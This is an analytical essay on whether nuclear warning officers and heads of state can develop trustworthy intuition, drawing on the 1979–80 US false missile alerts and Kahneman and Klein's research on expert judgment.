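# Whether intuitive expertise can form for nuclear alerts that have never been real

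## How a missile warning travels from sensor to head of state

Missile early warning means detecting incoming missiles soon enough for a country's leaders to take cover, protect their forces or fire back. In 1957 the United States completed a line of radars to detect Soviet bombers, and in 1961 it completed a set that could detect long-range missiles, according to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. No warning system has ever detected a real nuclear attack, because the only two in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, happened before such systems were built. Every alarm so far has had another cause, such as a faulty part, an exercise or a harmless launch.

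People who judge well at a glance have usually met many similar situations and learned how each one turned out. Nuclear warning is an unusual case of expert judgment because the officers who read the sensors have seen thousands of signals but never an attack, and a head of state may never have faced even a false alarm. How far experience can help each of them depends on what information reaches them, how many minutes they have, and what they must decide.

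### From the plume to the command post

Suppose that Russia fires a missile at the United States from a silo. The rocket motor burns for the first few minutes and gives off intense infrared light, which American satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect within minutes of liftoff. Some of these satellites stay above one point on the equator. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the satellites of that time started the warning process. The system compared each new infrared signature with signatures from earlier Soviet missiles. Those missiles had all been launched for tests, training or other peaceful purposes, so even at this first step the system had no signature from a real attack to compare against.

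Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a missile launch in infrared. Operators have to make the system sensitive enough to avoid missing a launch without overwhelming the duty officers with irrelevant reports. Two senators, asked by the chairman of the Armed Services Committee to investigate a run of false alerts, called this balance "a continuing problem."

Once the motor burns out, the missile coasts through space, and ground-based radars take over. The United States has them in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. A radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the radar report of a missile from a distant silo arrives well after the satellite's. The radar report adds the missile's track, which computers use to estimate where it will land.

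In 1980, four command posts received the results: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that center's alternate in Maryland. The satellites and a newer radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor sent its data only to NORAD, which analyzed it and passed on the result. A duty officer in Nebraska could therefore compare two displays for a submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one from NORAD.

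### Two-sensor confirmation

The United States seeks support from two kinds of sensor before treating a missile warning as sound. The military calls this "dual phenomenology," which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains as the use of "two independent information sources using different physical principles," such as radar and infrared satellites. The reasoning is that whatever fools one kind of sensor will probably not fool the other. Solar glare can resemble a missile's plume, for example, but it gives no radar echo of a missile. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that in 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would have detected no missile plume to support that report.

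On October 3, 1979, the lack of a second report helped stop a false missile warning from going further. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command center telephoned William Odom, a military assistant on the White House national security staff. One of three West Coast radars had indicated, with "high confidence," a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom described the call that day in a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The duty officer considered a further conference call with the national security adviser and the defense secretary, but dropped the matter when no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. A second radar is a weaker check than the full rule requires because it relies on the same physics as the first.

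Even the full rule does not catch faults that occur after the sensor data have been merged. The false alerts that the two senators investigated came from a bad chip in the equipment that wrote NORAD's outgoing messages. The rule also cannot establish the purpose of a launch. When another country tests a missile, the satellite and the radar may both correctly report a launch that is not an attack.

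### The three conferences of 1979–80

When data were ambiguous, the command posts conferred by telephone, at up to three levels. The lowest was the *missile display conference*, in which duty officers compared their data. There were more than 1,600 of these in 1979, nearly all routine. Each ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America.

If he thought a threat was possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also started precautions to help forces survive, including preparing airborne command posts for takeoff. Hart and Goldwater counted four of these conferences in 1979 and 1980. The causes were the falling rocket body in October, simulated attack data that got into NORAD's live computer in November, a Soviet training launch in March, and the bad chip in June.

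The highest level was the *missile attack conference*, which was to include the president. When the senators reported, no real warning had ever led to one, though President Carter had joined one as a drill in October 1977 (National Security Archive, 2024). According to a White House table of procedures from February 1977, a threat assessment conference would become a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD rated its assessment "medium" or "high" (National Security Archive, 1977). The president would join the call when the senior participant asked for him, and nobody needed to approve it.

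A president would therefore have been brought in only after other people had sorted the information. Odom took some comfort in knowing that the White House switchboard worked and that he could have connected the president at once on October 3. But he admitted that the president would have received only data too uncertain to support a confident decision.

### What is public about today's system

The sensors are newer, but the process is much the same. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system gathers data from satellites and ground sensors, including sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and the military still applies two-sensor confirmation to the data. Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that detection and tracking are partly automated, but people interpret the data and assess the threat.

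The most detailed publicly available procedures come from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The military released it in 2018 with parts blacked out, and may have replaced it since. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines it closely. The instruction divides warning into detection (picking an event out of the noise), discrimination (working out whether the event threatens anyone) and notification (telling the command centers). NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, and Strategic Command's commander takes over if the responsible command cannot. The instruction also names a National Event Conference and a National Threat Conference, which suggests a series of escalating conferences like the one used in 1980.

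Under the instruction, commanders accept more false reports of short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad in exchange for speed. Warning of an attack on the homeland must be "unambiguous," a word that recurs throughout, but the instruction also states that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a research group, thinks it misleading, perhaps delusional, to design procedures around unambiguous information. The record of 1979–80 supports him, since Odom's radar reported high confidence in a missile that did not exist.

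### Launch under attack and the minutes it leaves

A missile from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on the president's launch authority. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) reproduces a passage in which Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of these arrangements, gave a range of 12 to 30 minutes.

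The deadline for a decision comes from an option called *launch under attack*, not from flight time alone. Launch under attack means firing one's own missiles after warning of an attack and before the incoming warheads land. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" the same way during the Cold War, as the National Security Archive's history of the policy (2019) shows. Missiles in silos cannot move, so an enemy can aim at them. To use them before the enemy destroys them, a president must give the order while the attack is still in the air. A president willing to lose them can wait, because submarines at sea and bombers that have already left their bases might survive to retaliate.

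Some rough arithmetic shows how little time the option leaves. The figures come from different decades, so the result is only an order of magnitude. The early missile warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, which puts radar confirmation about halfway through a 30-minute flight. A 1975 report by the RAND research organization found that American silo missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Then

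30 − 15 − 7 = 8 minutes

remain for NORAD's assessment, the conferences, the briefing and the president's decision. Satellites give 25 to 30 minutes' notice. A president who acted on their report alone would gain at least ten minutes, and would give up the second sensor to get them. For a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight, taking off the same seven minutes leaves eight for everything, including detection. With Blair's 12 minutes it leaves five.

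The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Hart and Goldwater added that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, so the warning system might work in full for only the first part of it.

Officials argued about launch under attack from the start. Harold Brown, who as defense secretary supported adding it to the war plan in the late 1970s, thought that the possibility would make a Soviet strike on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive." Odom wanted it cancelled. He argued that warning systems were not good enough to establish that the silos were the target, and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos." A Reagan directive set a middle course in which the United States would not rely irrevocably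 on launch on warning but would keep Moscow uncertain.

Today's defenders point out that the president can always wait, and that advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They may be right about the advisers. But a leader would still have to recognize, within minutes and under great pressure, that the data are ambiguous enough to justify waiting, and no leader has had to make that judgment about a real attack.

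### Who answers which question

The people in the warning chain must judge whether the sensor is working, whether an attack is under way, and what to do. Experience bears on each of these questions differently.

The crews at the sensors and in the command posts judge whether the equipment is working. On June 3, 1980, the display in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Within minutes, the officers at all four posts decided that the data were false because the sensors themselves had detected nothing, the numbers did not increase as they would in a launch, and different posts had different figures. Engineers later traced the fault to a chip, so the crews learned that they had been right.

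NORAD's commander judges whether a launch is an attack on North America. In March 1980, working sensors detected real missiles that Soviet forces had fired from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The area that one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a memo in the National Security Archive, the threat assessment conference lasted five minutes, until the officers could place the impacts in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. If the track had ended in Oregon, the officers would have had to judge the purpose of the launch, which depends on politics as well as physics.

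The president alone decides how to respond. The president can take advice, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president chooses among plans prepared in advance or, if there is time, can ask Strategic Command to draw up a new one. Hart and Goldwater wanted the people who assess an attack kept separate from those who respond to it, because both jobs would come at "a time of incredible tension and pressure" and call for different considerations. With this separation, the president must act on an assessment that other people have made, with little time to question it.

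Less is public about Russia. Blair wrote that the presidents of both countries would be under enormous pressure to decide quickly, and that Russia faces comparable deadlines, so the Russian president also appears to answer the question of what to do. It is harder to document who answers the other two questions. The National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy "largely undocumented." Soviet officials at first thought their warning systems were too poor to justify a quick launch, and according to Blair, launch on warning became central only as those systems improved. Remarks by President Putin in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia still plans to strike back on warning.

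The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter in case an American strike killed the leadership before it could order retaliation. If nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leaders was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile silos. Those officers would have had to decide what to do without a head of state, but they would not have had to judge a warning, because the explosions would already have shown that the attack was real.

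## When an expert's intuition can be trusted

Eight minutes is not enough time to list the possible responses to a missile warning, work out how each might end and pick the best. People under such pressure tend to act on intuition, and Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, expect nuclear decision-makers to do the same. The reliability of an officer's or a leader's intuition depends on how it formed. Psychologists have studied this mainly in jobs where people soon learn whether they were right, such as nursing and firefighting, but their conclusions are specific enough to apply to missile warning.

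### Intuition as recognition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying people whose intuition worked. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but found that they mostly agreed.

Both accepted a definition of intuition from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters. A cue in the situation calls up a memory that contains the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. A chess master spots a strong move at once in much the same way that a child recognizes a dog. The master has stored more patterns, perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 by one estimate.

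A memory test shows how much this skill depends on what the expert has seen before. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes how chess masters who glanced at a position from a real game recalled it more accurately than novices did. When the experimenters placed the pieces at random, the masters lost their advantage.

Klein found that fire commanders relied on recognition to make decisions when lives were at stake. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), a study for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 commanders, who had 23 years' experience on average, about incidents that had tested them. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted in more than one way. The commanders had compared options at fewer than 12 percent of these points. At 127 of them, they had recognized a familiar kind of situation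 and known from that what to do. They made about 78 percent of the decisions in under a minute, and often did not feel that they had decided anything.

Klein calls this *recognition-primed decision*. The commander matches the situation to a familiar pattern, which suggests what to watch for, what should happen next and what to do. He then imagines the action playing out. He orders it if it works, adjusts it if it nearly works, and turns to the next most typical action if it fails. Klein (2008) describes the matching as intuitive and the imagining as deliberate.

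One rescue shows the whole sequence. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, from the supports of a road sign. The commander first thought of a rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, and could not think of a simple way to use it differently. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles from behind. He had considered all three in less than a minute. The belt was too big for her and she slipped out of it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The method stops at the first action that looks workable, and the commander realized only later that an ordinary rope would have been better.

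Experts also recognize when a pattern breaks. In another case, a firefighter led his men into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had too little effect, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense." Klein and colleagues thought the mismatch had been the cue, because heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together.

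These interviews are better evidence of how commanders make decisions than of whether those decisions are good. The researchers relied on the commanders' memories and did not set out to judge whether each decision was right. Later chess experiments give firmer support for expert intuition, because the first moves that came to players' minds were much better than chance.

The fire study also offers some evidence that officers rely less on recognition when a fire is unfamiliar. A fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week, and the local officers had never dealt with anything like it. They relied on recognition at 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. They also had more time and usually conferred in groups, which may explain part of the difference. A president facing a nuclear warning would also have an unfamiliar problem, but would not have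 the extra time.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must provide *valid cues*, observable signs that reliably accompany what is happening or what will happen next. The person must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and fast, clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The signs did indicate infection, and the nurses had learned them by watching many babies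 and seeing which fell ill.

Stock pickers get plenty of practice and see new prices all day, but they lack valid cues. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have bid up the price. People who predict political events years ahead seem to have the same problem. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who followed such forecasts over many years, found that highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the specialists, because they think large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

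Feedback can be inadequate even when the cues are adequate. Larrick and Feiler point out that weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, whereas political forecasters may wait years for an ambiguous result. A person can also have skill in one part of a job and none in another, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. It is therefore safer to ask whether intuition can be trusted for a particular judgment than for a whole profession.

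### Why confidence is no sign of accuracy

Kahneman and Klein hold that officers cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition came from skill. A skilled judgment and a bad guess both come to mind immediately as a single answer, with no sign of which one it is.

They illustrate this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic would show that it costs 5, yet about half the students tested at leading American universities gave the wrong answer.

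People's confidence depends heavily on whether pieces of information agree with one another, and much less on whether the information is reliable. Weak but repetitive evidence can therefore make people very sure. A false missile warning can also be consistent. The simulated attack data that got into NORAD's live computer in November 1979 came from a planned scenario, so its parts could agree with one another even though no missiles were in the air.

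As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and had a powerful sense of knowing how each would turn out. That feeling persisted even though statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

Senior officials can be overconfident. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that things a person calls 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time. American weather forecasters have come very close to this for rain. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who judged how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. The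 error was larger at the top of the scale, which means these officials were especially prone to believe false statements.

The survey measured quick answers to questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, not how officers handle sensor data. Careful work can produce underconfidence instead, as a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found. Two minutes of training made the surveyed officials noticeably less overconfident. But a nuclear decision is one of the few high-level decisions that might be made as quickly as the survey answers, and nothing in the results supports treating an official's certainty as evidence.

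### The lens model

Psychologists can put numbers on part of this. The *lens model*, which goes back to Egon Brunswik in the 1950s, treats both the world and the judge as ways of combining the same cues. Take a forecaster who predicts rainfall from air pressure, wind and humidity. A statistician fits one equation that predicts the actual rainfall from those cues, and another that predicts the forecaster's judgments from them. Leaving out a term for whatever the two equations miss, the forecaster's accuracy is

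r = G · Re · Rs

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations, and it is high when the judge gives each cue about the right weight. Re measures how well the cues predict the outcome. Rs measures how consistently the judge applies his or her own method from case to case.

Suppose that a very good judge has G = 0.95 and Rs = 0.9. In a predictable environment, with Re = 0.9, the result is

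0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77

Now move the same judge, with the same skill, to an environment where Re = 0.2:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.17

The judge has not changed, and even a perfect judge, with G and Rs both equal to 1, could not do better than 0.2 there. Larrick and Feiler's limiting case is a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn and a run of correct calls is luck.

People do fairly well by this measure. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, accuracy was 0.55, G was 0.81, Rs was 0.80 and Re was 0.79. G and Rs were almost unrelated to Re, so people weighted cues as well, and applied their methods as steadily, in noisy environments as in predictable ones. An officer's discipline and consistency are therefore poor evidence that the cues are predictive.

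A correlation between judgments and outcomes can be calculated only if the outcomes vary. Every missile alarm so far has been false, so the correlation between a crew's judgments and real attacks is undefined, and more false alarms would not change that. For the same reason, nobody can calculate Re for a real attack from the record, and anyone who calls it high or low has to argue from other kinds of evidence.

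### Kind and wicked learning environments

In the early twentieth century, a New York physician became known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could, but he was infecting the patients himself. He believed that the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues, without washing his hands between them. The patients he picked out then fell ill, and each new case made him more confident in his ability.

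Robin Hogarth, a psychologist who studied how people learn from experience, used this story to explain what he called a *wicked* learning environment. Feedback in such an environment is missing, sparse or misleading, so experience can teach the wrong lesson. In a *kind* environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it connects each judgment to its result. (Unal and colleagues call nuclear policy a "wicked problem," but they mean one whose parties cannot even agree on what the problem is.)

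A wicked learning environment can sometimes be fixed. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from a business publication, quotes Hogarth's example of emergency room doctors, who rarely see how their patients fare after leaving. Diseases still have valid cues, and a hospital could fix much of the problem by sending the doctors their patients' outcomes. Nuclear alerts have no similar fix, because none has ever been real and so there are no outcomes of real attacks to send.

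*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the idea more exact by comparing two sets of cases. The *learning setting* contains the cases a person learns from, and the *target setting* contains the cases the person must later judge. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically.

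Their running example is a manager who hires people on the basis of a test. He never sees how low scorers would have done, because he does not hire them. If the best local graduates stop applying, his past experience no longer represents the current applicants. If he gives new recruits excellent mentors, the test will look better at identifying good workers than it is. And if he judges by appearance, which has no bearing on the work, his learning setting has nothing in common with his target setting.

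A warning crew resembles the manager who never sees the low scorers. Its learning setting consists of faults, tests, exercises and harmless launches, while its target setting also includes a real attack. Hogarth and colleagues note that larger samples may not help when the mismatch is systematic. The command posts held more than 1,600 missile display conferences in 1979, and could have held ten times as many without observing a real attack. Even people who know that observations are missing have no clear rule for correcting for them, and they often avoid the problem by assuming that the two settings match.

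A head of state who has never faced a nuclear alarm would have to draw on experience of elections, negotiations and perhaps conventional wars. Some of that could help in judging a foreign leader's motives, but it would be hard to tell how much, because no president has decided how to respond to such an alarm and learned the result.

### The argument against nuclear intuition

The case against trusting anyone's intuition about a real attack can now be put in steps:

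1. Skilled intuition develops only where there are valid cues.
2. It develops only in people who have practiced with those cues and received quick, clear feedback.
3. The warning of a real attack would not provide valid cues.
4. Nobody has practiced on real attacks or received feedback about one.
5. Therefore nobody has skilled intuition about a real attack.

Intuition about nuclear alerts can be trusted only if there are valid cues and people have had practice with them. If either is missing, the other can't make up for it, so anyone defending nuclear intuition has to show that both conditions are met.

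The best supported part of the argument is that skill needs both cues and practice. Kahneman and Klein agreed on this despite starting from opposing views, and it fits an earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau of which professions develop real expertise. Test pilots, livestock judges and weather forecasters can learn from repeated, fairly predictable cases, while stockbrokers cannot. People without skill will still have intuitions, though, and some will be right. An officer who felt sure that an attack was real might be correct, but neither he nor anyone else would have good grounds for relying on the feeling.

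The argument does not rule out skill at noticing that something is unfamiliar. The firefighter in the house above the basement fire noticed that the fire was not behaving like the ones he knew, without recognizing that it was in the basement. A crew that knows its false alarms well might likewise notice that a warning did not look like any of them. This would be useful, but the warning could still be a new sort of fault rather than an attack. The firefighter could also respond safely and with little loss, by taking his men outside and finding out the cause later. Officers can call a conference or get aircraft ready to take off, but a president cannot call back missiles after launching them.

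A real attack could provide some valid cues. The heat of a rocket motor and the path of a coasting missile follow from physics, and engineers can check both on test launches because a missile flies in much the same way whatever its purpose. When the sensors and computers are working, these cues should be highly valid for judging whether a missile is in flight and where it will land.

An enemy's intentions are much less regular. This may help explain why Shanteau's review counted photo interpreters, who identify what is in an image, among the professions with real expertise, but not intelligence analysts, who often have to judge what other people are planning. An enemy also has a reason to make an attack look harmless for as long as possible, whereas nurses looking for infection in a newborn don't face deliberate deception.

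The poor record of political forecasters does not settle whether warning officers can develop skill, because the forecasters were trying to predict events years ahead. A warning officer would be judging something already under way, and a large attack would leave many more traces than a plan for one. Skill is also possible against a scheming opponent. Poker players get better with practice even though their opponents hide their cards and bluff. Kahneman and Klein list both poker and warfare as highly valid environments despite their uncertainty, because good moves reliably improve the odds.

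Their inclusion of warfare is a serious problem for the argument that intuitive expertise cannot form for nuclear alerts because valid cues are missing. They do not mention nuclear war, and their judgment draws on experience of wars that people have fought many times. But if hidden intentions do not rule out valid cues in ordinary war, they do not obviously do so in nuclear war, where such cues may exist even though no one has had the chance to learn them.

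Whether a president could develop reliable intuition is a separate question. Kahneman and Klein's definition of validity also covers stable links between cues and the results of possible actions. A president would need to know which response, in which circumstances, leads to fewer deaths or an earlier end to the war. No leader has ever responded to a nuclear missile attack, either by launching during it or by waiting it out, so nobody knows how strong these links are.

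Strictly speaking, nobody has practiced on a real nuclear attack, and the case against trusting intuition about alerts depends mostly on this fact. Kahneman and Klein's example of missing practice is firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Those firefighters might have known a great deal about fires, but they had had no chance to learn about a fire in those conditions.

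High validity does not make up for missing experience. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the US Navy's most advanced ships, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down. Kahneman and Klein might count the setting as highly valid, since it was a form of warfare. The Navy responded to the mistake by paying for research into how people decide under stress.

People can sometimes learn from other people's experience when they have none of their own. Larrick and Feiler give the example of poisonous mushrooms, which most of us avoid without having tried one. Medical students learn about rare diseases from other doctors' cases in the same way. But someone must have had the experience first, and nobody has ever received a warning of a real nuclear attack, so there is no one to learn from.

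The best argument that officers could develop intuition about nuclear alerts is that imagined experience may count as practice. Kahneman and Klein write that fire commanders built up their patterns through "both real and virtual experience." The commanders had fought many fires and had probably imagined many more over years of thinking and talking about the work. If imagined fires can add to a commander's skill, imagined attacks might add to an officer's. Karelaia and Hogarth's results give this argument some support, because the most effective feedback in the learning studies they reviewed was information about how the task worked. An instructor who knows which cues matter can explain them, so the student does not have to discover them one outcome at a time.

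Hogarth and his colleagues found something similar with simulations. When people watched the outcomes of a random process one after another, they gave quite accurate answers to problems that people usually get wrong. But the researchers knew the true probabilities and had built them into the simulation. Fire commanders had a comparable check, since they would sooner or later test a mistaken idea about how flames spread against a real fire.

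The writer of a nuclear exercise can check only part of the script that way. Test launches can show whether the simulated missiles fly correctly. The size of the attack, its timing and the enemy's reasons for starting it come from the writer's beliefs, so an officer who gets the "right" answer has shown that he agrees with the writer. Other professions that rehearse for rare emergencies provide some evidence of how much people can learn from such practice.

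## What warning crews can learn from faults, tests and harmless launches

Besides taking part in exercises, warning officers spend years handling signals from live sensors, and they learn soon afterwards what caused most of them. They can become experts in some parts of the job without ever seeing a nuclear attack.

Kahneman and Klein think that fractionated expertise of this kind is normal in most professions. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. Auditors who are skilled with hard figures, such as what customers owe a company, may be much worse at spotting fraud, where someone is trying to deceive them. A nuclear attack would be uncommon, like hail, and deliberate, like fraud. People often can't tell where the limits of their own skill are, so the best guide to those limits in warning crews is what events they have met and what each kind could have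 taught them.

### An ordinary year on duty

The command posts held 1,622 missile display conferences in 1979. Hart and Goldwater classed 1,544 of them as routine, while the other 78 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. That is about twelve a day, so an officer on an eight-hour shift would have sat through about four. Over those eighteen months, about one conference in a thousand led to a threat assessment conference.

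Every routine conference had a physical cause. A sensor had picked up something real, or staff had moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. Test launches were another regular source of practice. Soviet forces carried out about 50 to 60 a year, according to *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Brown to President Carter. Duty officers dismissed most quickly because the missiles were heading in harmless directions. A few lasted long enough, or looked strange enough, for the Strategic Air Command to alert its bomber crews or have them start their engines.

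Officers got quicker and clearer feedback than people in most professions. Those who doubted an alarm would know within half an hour, and usually much sooner, whether they had been right, because any real missile would have landed by then. Officers could learn what reflected sunlight, a training launch or a falling rocket body looked like on the equipment, and could keep testing that knowledge. But North America was never under attack, so practice made them better at finding harmless explanations and gave them no chance to learn how a real attack might resemble a harmless event.

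Warning crews had less practice with faults in their own computers. NORAD officials told the senators that a computer or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Before June 1980 nobody recorded these incidents, so an officer who was off duty during one had no record of it to study.

### A real launch with a harmless ending

The Soviet launch of submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in March 1980 shows how quickly crews could learn from a real event. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), a memo from the next day, mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four. Officers were used to launches from that area, but they worried about one missile's "threat fan", which reached the tip of Oregon. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that a threat fan is the range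 of places a missile might hit, judging by its direction and path.

The Strategic Air Command changed the readiness of its forces at 9:30 p.m. Washington time on March 14. Two minutes later, NORAD and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and the president's airborne command post began to roll. Odom joined the call within a minute, and it was over in five minutes. He thought the officers might not have needed the conference, but he had heard enough on the line to think it prudent.

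This was a very good lesson for a crew because the sensors were working, the missiles were real, and the officers could find out where they would land by continuing to watch. Anyone who saw a similar fan the next month could have compared it with a real case. But the officers had learned about Soviet training, and they still had no experience of a track that stayed on Oregon until the end.

### Three false alarms from one chip

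Ten weeks later, on May 28, 1980, the crews faced alarms that no missile launch had caused. The display at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the display at the alternate command center in Maryland showed 9,000, just as briefly. The displays at NORAD and the Pentagon showed none. Nobody alerted any forces, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

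On June 3 the false figures lasted long enough to trigger procedures. Brown described that night to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and NORAD gave its own times in a talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The timeline below combines the two with Hart and Goldwater's account. It starts from the first false threat, at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time, and some times are approximate.

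| Minute | What happened on June 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later the number rises, and it soon reaches 200. |
| 2 | The duty officer there sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. |
| 2–6 | The display clears. NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch. The crews shut down their engines but stay on board. |
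| 6 | The same display shows 2,020 long-range missiles. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference. Soon the display shows 220 long-range missiles, all of them marked as having already landed. |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 24 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
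| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 29 | NORAD gives a formal "no." |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert. |

The figures came from a message that NORAD sent constantly to the other posts to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. (This doesn't obviously explain the 9,000 missiles of May 28.)

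The officers at NORAD could not see the false figures because their own screen received its data by another route. They also had no display of what they were sending to the other posts. When an officer in Nebraska described 200 missiles, the NORAD officers were best placed to explain them, but their screen showed none.

Engineers then tried to reproduce the fault. They put the computers back into their June 3 arrangement and added software to catch the error if it returned. The error returned on the afternoon of June 6, and the software did not stop it. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 long-range missiles. Within seconds the Pentagon's display showed 6 and the Maryland post's showed 2,020. After two minutes the bomber crews were again running to their aircraft, and the Pentagon had called a missile display conference. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the figures.

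That conference ended four minutes after the first false display. False figures kept appearing for another ten minutes, and the Strategic Air Command held its alert for three minutes after the last of them. GAO's auditors later listed a threat assessment conference for June 6, but a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept the incident below that level.

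The officers had clearly learned something in three days. They took 18 minutes to close the conference on June 3 but about two on June 6, when they also left the president's command aircraft where it was. One recent example with a known answer was enough for them to recognize the next. The bomber alert still went out after two minutes, as it had on June 3.

Feedback about the cause of the alarm was slower and less certain than feedback about whether an attack was real. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and the president put an exclamation mark in the margin, according to the National Security Archive. The engineers' final conclusion may well be right, since the false figures appeared only when the equipment containing the chip was in use. But the crews had to handle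 the second alarm before anyone could tell them exactly what had gone wrong in the first.

Repairs also limit how much such experience helps with later alerts. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and added a display of everything it sent out. Crews were then unlikely to see random twos again, so their skill at recognizing them became much less useful. GAO found in 1985 that false events "have not stopped." Once engineers remove a familiar fault, the next one is more likely to be new to the people on duty.

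### Whether checklists or judgment failed

Hart and Goldwater thought the people had done well, because they had caught the error and taken no irreversible step. Brown went further, telling Carter that the officers had known from the start that the alarm was probably false. Their equipment showed sensor readings on the same boards as the computer's figures, and the sensor readings were blank.

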